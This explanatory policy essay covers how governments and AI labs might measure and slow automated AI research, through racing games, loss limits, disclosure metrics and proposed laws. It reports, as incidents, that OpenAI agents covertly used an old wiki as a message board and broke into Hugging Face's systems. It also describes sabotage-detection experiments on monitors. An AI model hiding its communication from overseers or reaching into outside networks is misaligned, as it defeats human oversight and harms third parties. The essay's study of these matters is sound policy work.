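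Which game the developers are playing depends on what a company would gain by racing alone. If they believe the winner would take the whole market, they are probably playing the first game. If they believe that rushing could destroy the winner along with everyone else, or that rivals would soon copy whatever the winner found, they are probably playing the second.

Public statements can't show which game the companies are in, because a company prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing in both. In June, Anthropic expressed conditional support for a pause, as one would expect from a company in either game. (By November, Amodei was calling a full pause infeasible and undesirable, and arguing instead for a slower pace.) One would also expect companies in either game to sign the 2026 statement on pacing automated AI research, since signing is easy and binds nobody. Such a statement changes nothing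 in the first game, but it could help a good deal in the second by giving each company a reason to think that the others want to hold back too.

Actions are better evidence. A company in the first game would speed up when a rival slowed down, but after OpenAI's setback in September, Anthropic delayed a training run. That is some evidence for the second game, though it is weak if Anthropic lost little by delaying. Small steps also help companies find out which game they are in. A company can wait 14 days to see whether others follow, and it loses little if nobody does. If others follow, a 60-day wait is less risky.

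Amodei puts American companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so they could slow down together by a few months and probably stay ahead. But Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years. If so, Chinese developers would catch up before an agreement without China had lowered the risk that far. Amodei appears to believe that much less delay would be enough, so much of their disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe.

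### Limits on how well a model predicts text

A vague promise to slow down is hard to keep and easy to reinterpret, so OpenAI has proposed a numerical measure of progress. In late November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers use perplexity. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* that the proposal came while METR's report and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis were unsettling many in the industry.

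Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, and lower is better. For each piece of a test text, p is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one eighth has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, which is the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options.

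Under Pachocki's proposal, each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until it had reached a particular milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed the same idea as two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*: there should be evolving limits on how far AI surpasses people, and a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They also say that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Constantin (2026) covers their proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

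The educational technologist Stephen Downes calls the proposal a "way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's essay (Downes, 2026). This is too harsh if the milestones are demanding, because a limit that moves only after a company solves a hard problem could hold for years. The criticism would be fair if the company that wants to cross a limit also judges whether it has met the milestone.

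Perplexity has some advantages as a yardstick. It changes smoothly and doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, although it cannot fall below the level set by the unpredictability of text itself. It also captures progress in algorithms, not just chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who prefers it to a limit on compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI published its own figures going back to GPT-3.5, although Pachocki acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. In the second game, a company that gives something away first makes its stated intentions easier for others to believe.

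Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also offered to work on shared measures. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, it is easy to game, and it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

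The problem with reinforcement learning looks the most serious for a limit on automated research. Loss is measured before that stage of training, when the model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep racing without breaking the agreement. It could stop pretraining and move its chips to reinforcement learning, producing a much better AI researcher with the same loss.

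This limit would also be unusually easy to game because, unlike with most benchmarks, a company would want its model to score badly. It could, for example, leave out of its training data the kind of text that appears in the test. The model's loss on that text would rise, though the model might be no worse at research. Adding other measurements, as Pachocki suggests, would make both tricks harder. The best additions would be measures of research itself, such as how much a new model increases its users' output.

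### Knowing that a rival has kept its word

Even a good measure is useless to a company that can't trust its rivals' numbers. In the first game, verification can change the payoffs as well as reassure people. Suppose a company that races alone is caught with probability d, after which its rival starts racing too and the cheat gets 1 instead of 4. The expected payoff from cheating is then 4 − 3d, which is less than the 3 from keeping the agreement if d is more than one third. If d is two thirds, the expected payoff is 2, as in the second game. Inspectors therefore don't need to catch every breach, but they do need to catch breaches early enough for the rival to respond.

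Some rules are easier to check than others. A large training run uses thousands of chips, so many employees would know whether it had been delayed. A 14-day wait is harder to check, because one team could breach it by asking a new model for ideas on day nine. A limit on loss would need a common unit and a common test text, kept secret so that nobody trained on it. Perplexity is a poor unit for this because it depends on how a model splits text into pieces. Suppose two models each need 600 bits to encode the same 1,000 bytes of text. If one splits the text into 250 pieces, its perplexity is about 5.3. If the other splits it into 200, its perplexity is 8. Both predict the text equally well, at 0.6 bits per byte, so a limit should be set in bits per byte.

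One possible approach is to let outsiders inspect a company. Anthropic has given METR and two other outside organisations what it calls employee-like access to its models, Johnson reports. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders like these check how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Knowing how compute is divided would be especially useful to a rival, since it would help show whether a company that had promised to slow down was still using its chips to make models more capable. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate.

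However, rivals would need to see whether a company was keeping to an agreement, and the secrecy that protects the company's discoveries also hides breaches. Anthropic has already dropped a planned check of its compute from METR's assessment. An agreement could preserve secrecy by letting an inspector see everything but report only whether the company had kept to the terms. Rivals would then have to trust the inspector. That might be hard if the inspector could lose its access for reporting a breach, so the agreement should not let a company dismiss its own inspector.

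Companies that agree to slow down also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required; Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel.

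Those carmakers were delaying something that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying something dangerous. American courts may not accept that difference as a defence. In 1978, a society of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap and unsafe construction. The court replied, in effect, that a group of competitors can't justify restricting competition by arguing that competition is dangerous. An AI agreement would differ in its details, and a narrow safety standard is easier to defend than a general slowdown, but a company's lawyers would still have reason to worry.

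Each company can still slow down on its own, announce what it is doing and hope that others follow. Anthropic's delay and its 14-day wait are examples, and under Pachocki's proposal, developers would also adopt the limits individually. Public announcements are safer than private talks, since a court could treat matching announcements as an illegal agreement if the companies had arranged them in secret. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. If a government required and supervised the limits, competition law would be much less of an obstacle, and the government could appoint inspectors no company could dismiss.

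## What would a government need to see?

Even an inspector whom no company can dismiss needs to know what to look for. The loop would form inside companies, perhaps in models they never release, and outsiders might notice little until those models began to act in the wider world. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Participants disagreed widely about how likely such a surprise was, but they broadly agreed that it was possible and that preparations should start now.

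In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics that would give some warning, and rate how hard each is to collect and how much it would reveal to competitors. Cunningham and colleagues list the data that outsiders would need to calculate the strength of the loop. It also matters when a government receives the data. In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in February and 26% in August. A government that received a report every February would have relied on the first figure for the rest of the year.

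### Spending on agents

The most useful missing number may be the share of a company's research budget spent on running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding rose a hundredfold, but that figure doesn't show how large the share is.

In their model, the work that agents do depends on how many are running and how capable they are. Estimates by Villalobos and Atkinson from 2023 imply that one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more agents. If the company divides its budget sensibly, the agents' share of the budget is also their weight in total research effort, so

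effort added by one point = value of a point in extra agents × agents' share of research spending

If agents take 20% of the budget, each point adds 3 to 6% to research effort. By the rough calibration described earlier, the loop sustains itself only if each point adds about 15%. Agents would need about half the budget to reach 15% under the higher estimate, and even the whole budget would fall just short under the lower one.

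The value of a point is very uncertain because the estimate combines two studies of different tasks and older models. A company may also misjudge how useful its agents are, and the share would then mainly reflect its managers' beliefs.

A high share can also make the loop look stronger than it is. Suppose staff and experimental compute both triple in a year, while compute for agents grows tenfold and takes 30% of the budget. Research effort has then grown about 4.3-fold. If algorithmic efficiency only tripled, the return to research is about 0.75 instead of 1, and each point has to add about 20% to research effort instead of 15%. A regulator therefore needs the growth of every input as well as the agents' share. (Even then the calculation assumes fairly steady growth, which a sudden surge of agents would upset.)

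Companies already track their compute closely, so they could report the agents' share of research compute more easily than most other figures. But the share could mislead. If a company learns to run its agents on half the chips, the share falls although the agents do just as much. The company might also give agents more chips simply because customers are using fewer, which would raise the share. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal use with customer use, since ordinary growth would raise both. Somebody also has to decide how to count an experiment that an agent launched. Toner and colleagues would separate compute for experiments designed mainly by people from compute for those designed mainly by AI, which would show how far managers trust the agents' judgement.

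### People against compute

As AI takes over work from people, compute should account for more of a company's research spending. Accountants could calculate this share from records they already keep for budgets and taxes. But the share also rises when compute gets more expensive or a company does a larger training run, even if AI does no more of the research. For example, a company that spends $1 billion on researchers and $3 billion on compute has a compute share of 75%, which becomes 82% if the price of compute rises by half.

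Staff numbers are no more reliable. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because each researcher can direct more AI work, so a company might keep hiring until quite late. Changes in the kind of staff it hires could be more informative. If it lays off junior research engineers while recruiting research scientists, it probably expects AI to take over the engineering first.

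A regulator would also want to know whether extra researchers, human or artificial, could make progress without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. If managers expected 5% more from doubling either alone and 80% more from doubling both, their answers would imply that adding one input helps little without adding the other. Managers could be wrong, but the survey costs far less than an experiment that assigns budgets to teams at random.

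### Faster algorithms, and who found them

A regulator could measure the growth of algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a company needs this year to reach last year's score on a test. This is close to what the loop would accelerate, but it does not identify the cause. A jump might come from AI systems doing research, better data or a larger training run. It also does not measure the best score a company can reach, which could stay at 75% while the compute needed to score 50% fell every year.

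Efficiency gains have become harder for outsiders to estimate because many frontier developers stopped publishing their training compute in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask for those figures. They also ask for measurements of efficiency at several sizes of training run, which would show whether the gains depend on a growing supply of chips. These measurements could be expensive, because a company might have to train models it had no other use for.

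A government could learn more about the cause from the share of advances that came from AI. Toner and colleagues describe this as the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve to be first author. The share depends on how advances are counted. Karpathy's agent is far ahead by number of discoveries, but together they saved less training time than Muon, a single human idea, did in a similar contest. A regulator should therefore ask how large each advance was, who chose the problem, and who solved it.

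Companies could also record how AI contributes to their biggest decisions, such as whether to start a large training run. Chan and colleagues suggest attaching a short questionnaire to the approval form, asking whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted largely unchanged. But researchers might play down the AI's part to protect their reputations.

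All these measures could miss the most important change. Research might be almost fully automated and still be held up by one task that only people can do. Under the strictest version of the ceiling described earlier, going from 95% to 99% automation raises the maximum speed-up from 20-fold to 100-fold, though it would look like a small improvement on a chart of automation.

The same data can also support opposite forecasts. Toner and colleagues found that someone who expects rapid progress can dismiss a weakness as the result of poor software tools, while someone who expects a plateau can say that the tasks AI has mastered were unusually easy to specify and check. One way to test the second view is to track how researchers spend their time. If they keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do, people will probably remain central even if research becomes very fast. If they do less and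 less besides approving the AI's proposals, a plateau looks less likely.

### Human review

Chan and colleagues define the *oversight gap* as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap, for example by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more than they can read.

A company could start by listing what its agents may do without approval, such as changing production code or launching a training run. But the list describes the rules, and a manager who approves 200 requests a day may not be reading them. Counting defects in AI-generated work gets closer to what actually happens, though a lower defect rate can be bad news:

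| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes by AI | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Actual defects | 50 | 200 |
| Share of defects that reviewers find | 60% | 20% |
| Reported defect rate | 3% | 1% |
| Defects nobody finds | 20 | 160 |

In this hypothetical case, the AI is as error-prone as before, but the company reports a large improvement even though eight times as many defects get through.

To tell the difference, a regulator needs to know how many defects the reviewers miss. Chan and colleagues propose an experiment that would help. A company would instruct an AI to sabotage research in a copy of its normal working environment, then count how often the company's monitors and reviewers notice. The experiment would test only the kinds of sabotage somebody thought to try, and wouldn't show how likely an AI is to attempt them unprompted.

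*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such experiments mostly test automated monitoring. They don't show whether the staff still understand the research, and neither do the figures Anthropic publishes. The paper also notes that nobody has settled what value of these metrics would mean the risk was too high, so a government could collect every number on the list and still not know when to act.

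### The best model inside and the best model outside

If a company's best internal model is much better than its best public one, the company may be keeping the internal model for research. Toner and colleagues consider this gap one of the easier things to disclose.

The gap should be measured in capability as well as months. If progress doubles in speed, a three-month delay represents twice as much improvement as before. A wide gap can have innocent causes. For example, Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models will widen its gap even if its agents do no more research than they did in the autumn. A narrow gap is only mildly reassuring, since a company can run the loop with a model it also sells.

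### Four ways to get the numbers

**Voluntary publication** is the main source of information today, and it lets the company choose the measure, the period and the wording. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing figures on AI-led research, oversight and compute, but its compute figures cover only the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, IT之家 reports. One week can be unrepresentative. OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure on 20 July, so its figures for that week would have looked very different from the next week's.

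Companies can also keep quiet about what embarrasses them. In September 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had taken over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to collaborate on tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months.

A company that wants investors may inflate its figures for how much research its AI does, and one that fears regulation may understate them. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) notes that METR's assessment appeared two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. This timing is a good reason not to depend on assessments that need the company's consent, though it does not make METR's conclusions wrong.

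**Legally required reports** remove a company's choice about whether to answer, but the company still collects the data and can interpret vague questions to suit itself. Standard definitions would help, though they could go out of date within months. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop who had worked in government also spoke well of what companies already told agencies informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict rules could give company lawyers more control over these conversations, so that officials would receive more documents but less candid information. That is a drawback, though a government that relies on informal talks can lose them whenever a company becomes less friendly.

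**Auditors with access** can check the company's numbers against its records, but their contract determines how much they can tell others. METR could not publish most of its best evidence, but it had secured the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic's plan to let in evaluators from several organisations should make it harder for the company to rely on one friendly auditor, though the company can still end the arrangement.

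A government body does not automatically have more power. AISI, for example, has described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration. An auditor with a legal right of entry could see what a company would prefer to withhold, if its staff knew where to look.

**Whistleblowers** are the only source a company cannot edit. They are useful mainly for facts that nobody thought to ask about, because each employee sees only part of the work and a government can't count on a leak when it needs one. Staff sometimes reveal a good deal without any scandal. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports an OpenAI employee's statement that the company has largely automated the training of new experimental models, with people still directing the experiments.

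Most legal protections for whistleblowers cover reports of illegal conduct, so they might not cover an employee who reported that AI had begun to choose the company's research directions. Automation could also weaken this source of information when it matters most, since a company that needed fewer researchers would have fewer people who could speak up.

### Would disclosure help rivals?

Companies object that these figures would help their competitors, and in some cases they are right. A detailed split of compute could show a rival which kinds of training were working well. But a competitor usually learns less from a figure than from a description of a method. A rival that learns that agents take 30% of another company's research budget has a reason to try more agents, but still has to work out how to make them useful.

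Chan and colleagues rate sensitivity separately from ease of collection:

| Measure | Ease of collection | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | moderate to high | low to moderate |
| Compute's share of research spending | high | moderate |
| What agents may do without approval | moderate to high | moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-generated work | low to moderate | moderate to high |
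| Split of compute between activities | moderate to high | high |
| AI's part in major decisions | low to moderate | high |

The objection is therefore weak for the figures in the first two rows, which companies could publish with little harm. For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, possibly with totals or averages for the whole industry.

Averages conceal companies' individual figures less well when only a few companies report. If three developers report an average of 20%, the one at 8% can calculate that the other two average 26%. Averages can also hide what a government is looking for. Five companies that each spend 20% of their research budgets on agents have the same average as four that spend 10% and one that spends 60%, but only the second group includes a company that may be near the threshold. The regulator therefore needs each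 company's own figure, even if the public sees only an average.

If reporting is confidential, the public can't check whether the government has understood the figures or acted on them. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI that it was not releasing publicly. Toner and colleagues suggest two tiers, with detailed reports for the government and more general ones for the public. The public reports could give the industry's highest figure and its average without naming the company with the highest. That would reveal an outlier, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals could probably guess which one it was.

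## Which rules could change the conditions or the incentives?

A government that can see the loop speeding up still needs some power to act. As of early December 2026, most rules that would directly slow automated AI research are proposals, and some are only days old.

| Rule | What it acts on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Reporting of risks, including those from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
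| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Act (European Union) | Models on the European market | In force, with fines for developers of general-purpose models possible since August 2026 |
| Chip licensing rule (US government) | Chinese companies' use of chips abroad | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | The most capable systems | Introduced in September 2026, not passed |
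| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (US Congress) | New data centres | Proposed, not passed |
| Great American AI Act (US Congress) | State laws on developing models | Discussion draft, not introduced |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (California) | Compute for automated research and early internal use of new models | Introduced on 7 December 2026 |
| Emergency shutdown power (California) | Models already running | Recommended in November 2026 |

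A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Federal bills that have not passed by then lapse, and somebody has to introduce them again.

### Models that never leave the company

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers models that a company uses but does not sell. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They must also report critical safety incidents and state whether internal use was involved.

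The definition of an incident is narrow. According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's servers could fall outside both categories if it hurt nobody and did not try to hide what it did.

Legislators had weakened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the changes included keeping the internal-use summaries confidential, dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The lower maximum equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

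A company can therefore obey SB 53 and still run the loop as fast as it likes, as long as it tells the state what it thinks of the risk. The law forbids misleading statements, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, so officials can hold a company accountable for what it says.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but it gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which most of the big American developers have signed, explains how to do this and includes loss of control among the risks it covers.

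The AI Act mainly applies once a company puts a model on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided these are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only does research, but regulators could reply that the research is essential to the next product. Until this is settled, the European rules are weakest for internal research models, which matter most to the feedback loop.

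### Banning the loop

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use. The wording is a serious problem because the summary leaves unclear which humans are meant, and current models outdo the average person at a great many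 tasks. If the sponsors meant the best expert in every field, the ban would apply only after the feedback loop had produced most of its gains in capability, and until then any restraint would have to come from the pause.

A ban on the process would avoid that difficulty. Casar has called a ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, Reason reports. In September, Stan reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026) that Representative Ro Khanna was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. California lawmakers introduced a package on 7 December that they said would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

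All of these rules need a definition that excludes ordinary programming. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement, a difficult distinction to make. A ban on using AI to build better AI would stop most of the coding at Anthropic. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A ban based on that description would currently stop nothing at Anthropic, which found no work that AI did without any human involvement. Later, a company could avoid the ban by giving one person a trivial role in the process.

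*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) breaks the process into steps, which is more useful for somebody drafting a law. It defines the process as an AI system proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes to itself or its successor with no human involvement. A law could require human involvement at one of these steps. Requiring it at integration would cost companies little and barely slow them. Requiring it at evaluation, already a bottleneck at Anthropic, would slow the loop a great deal, and companies would then have a strong reason to make the reviews as quick as the law allowed.

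### A cap and a waiting period

California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act would restrict AI self-improvement without banning it outright. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of computing power that the biggest developers can devote to recursive self-improvement, and make them wait before using new models internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust both limits every quarter. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill with the backing of the attorney general, Rob Bonta. Becker said it would apply to the five laboratories moving fastest, but did not name them.

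Developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute, and independent evaluators would check these reports. This requirement alone would fill one of the largest gaps in what outsiders know.

The effect of the cap is less obvious. If each new model adds to research effort in proportion to the agents' share of the budget, halving the share might seem to halve what each model adds. But that relationship holds only if the company chose the share itself. Suppose research effort is proportional to

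(agents)^0.2 × (everything else)^0.8

and a cap cuts the number of agents to a quarter of what the company would have run. Research effort falls by about 24%. After that, agents that are 1% better still add about 0.2% to research effort, exactly as they did before. The company is working at a lower level, but the loop is as strong as ever.

This answer depends on the assumption in the formula about how easily people can do the agents' work. If they can do it easily, scarce agents matter less, and the cap also weakens the loop. If they can't, scarce agents become the bottleneck, and improving them raises output by a larger percentage than it would without the cap. So the cap would reliably provide more time, but nobody knows whether it would stop an acceleration.

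The cap on the share of chips used for automated research would also have to keep shrinking. If a company's chips and the number of agents each chip can run both triple every year, a fixed share allows nine times as many agents after a year. To hold the number of agents steady, the state would have to cut the cap by about 42% every quarter. A company could also get around part of the cap by buying more chips. Under a 10% limit, it could add 1,000 chips for automated research by adding 9,000 for other purposes. That would be expensive, but plausible for a company that is already growing.

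Safety work can also be hard to distinguish from work on capabilities. An experiment that makes a model easier to supervise may also make it more capable, and the company has an interest in calling it safety work. Evaluators could catch crude attempts to relabel capabilities work, but they would find it harder to settle honest disagreements.

The waiting period seems more robust, because it would limit how short a generation can become. It would also turn Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait into a rule for all five companies, so none would fall behind the others by waiting. The state might be slow to lengthen the period, though. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says officials would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options. These steps are sensible protections against arbitrary rules, but they take time.

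Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* reports that a draft federal bill with sponsors from both parties, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws on developing AI models for three years after it passed. If the bill became law as written, California's cap might never take effect.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are easier to count than research. A federal rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires companies to have a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Data centres outside China had let Chinese developers use Nvidia chips without importing them.

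The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If that is right, the rule slows Moonshot's loop considerably. It does not slow the American developers, who may be able to rent some of the chips that Chinese companies can no longer use.

The rule changes the race by giving American companies a longer lead, which leaves them more room for caution, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. But they could also use the extra time to race each other. A developer that is short of chips for years has a strong reason to look for algorithms that need fewer of them, and others could then copy those algorithms.

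A limit on everybody's chips would be different. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed one earlier in 2026 in the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law.

A moratorium on new chips would stop an acceleration only if the software loop were too weak to sustain it alone. If the software loop had a strength of 0.56 and the slower loop through revenue and chips added 0.5, the total would be 1.06, just enough for progress to accelerate by itself. Stopping all new chips would remove the 0.5, and progress would fade. But if the software loop alone had a strength of 1.1, progress would keep accelerating on the chips that companies already had. The moratorium would still slow progress in that case, but it would only postpone the problem.

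Developers could also build abroad. The bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable safety laws, which at present would mean most of the world. American officials would then have to police a global market in these valuable chips. Within the United States, a moratorium would give companies that already own large data centres an advantage over those that don't, so it might leave fewer developers competing.

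### Making recklessness expensive

A law can change what a company stands to lose instead of telling it what to do. In the first of the two games described earlier, a company gains one unit by racing, whatever its rival does. An expected penalty of more than one unit would therefore make holding back the better choice in every case, without agreement or trust between the companies.

Real penalties are far smaller than this. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to Legal Dive. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the maximum fine for a later violation would have been $150 million. That is far more than SB 53 allows, but less than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter.

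Criminal penalties don't depend on how much money a company has. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that a California bill introduced in December would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. The prospect of prison gives executives a stronger reason to be careful than any fine could, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or they had reached outside networks. It might have been less forthcoming if each one could have led to a prosecution. A law could reduce this problem by making prompt reporting a defence and concealment a more serious crime than losing control of a model.

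Prosecutors can bring some cases under existing law. Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in November, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by failing to put proper safeguards in place. If California wins, developers will know that they can be liable for internal tests, at least when those tests harm someone outside the company.

Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for risk before anything went wrong. An insurer that charged less for a well-run laboratory would also have a reason to inspect it. But insurers normally set prices from past losses, and there is no record of catastrophes caused by automated AI research. Expert estimates of the yearly chance of such an accident differ by more than a factor of 100, and the fair premium varies in proportion. For an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, a fair premium is $10 million a year at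 a yearly chance of 0.01% and $1 billion at 1%.

American law requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, and if an accident costs more than the operator's policy covers, all the operators contribute to a common fund. A similar fund for AI would give each developer a financial interest in how carefully its rivals work. But the nuclear scheme also caps the industry's total liability, which protects companies from the full cost of the disasters that would worry a regulator most.

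### Letting competitors agree

Some developers say they would slow down if others did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, quotes several of them, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January that he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused. Competition law makes it risky for developers to arrange a slowdown among themselves.

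A government can remove that risk. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. A safety agreement between AI developers could take the same form, with officials present at the discussions and a public record of the terms.

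Such permission would do little unless each company wants to hold back and mainly fears that its rivals will not. The largest companies could also use it as cover for a cartel, by agreeing on standards in the name of safety that exclude startups or keep prices high. Limiting the exemption to training schedules and waiting periods, with nothing about prices or customers, would reduce this danger. The president would also have to find that conditions may threaten national defence, so the route is open only if the administration wants to use it.

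### The power to switch a model off

Other proposals address what happens if these measures fail and a company loses control of a model. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules and revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). Experts he had convened then recommended that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, and that companies develop verified shutdown procedures. None of these proposals is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

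According to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026), Newsom's plan describes several layers of intervention, so "kill switch" is a misleading name for it. The plan would also cut the time companies have to report most incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which may matter more than the layers of intervention. If automated research ever produced a new generation of models every two weeks, a report that took 15 days would describe a model the company had already replaced.

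A shutdown can stop agents from running, but the company would keep their discoveries, such as a better training method, and could use them once the emergency was over. The state would also be unable to stop a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

Officials would also hesitate to order a shutdown. In the third quarter, switching off all of Anthropic's models for a day would have cost the company about $185 million in revenue, and probably cost its customers more. If the feared accident would do $10 billion of damage, a one-day shutdown would have to lower the chance of it by about two percentage points to justify the company's lost revenue alone. Officials would have to make that judgement within hours, using evidence that comes mostly from the company. The rule would work better if companies could isolate one model, or only the agents doing research, because officials would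 be more willing to take a cheaper step early.

### The case for leaving developers alone

The Trump administration opposes most of this. On 19 November, Donald Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Earlier that month, according to Reuters, he had said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. In practice, the administration has been much more willing to restrict Chinese companies' access to chips than to restrict American companies' research.

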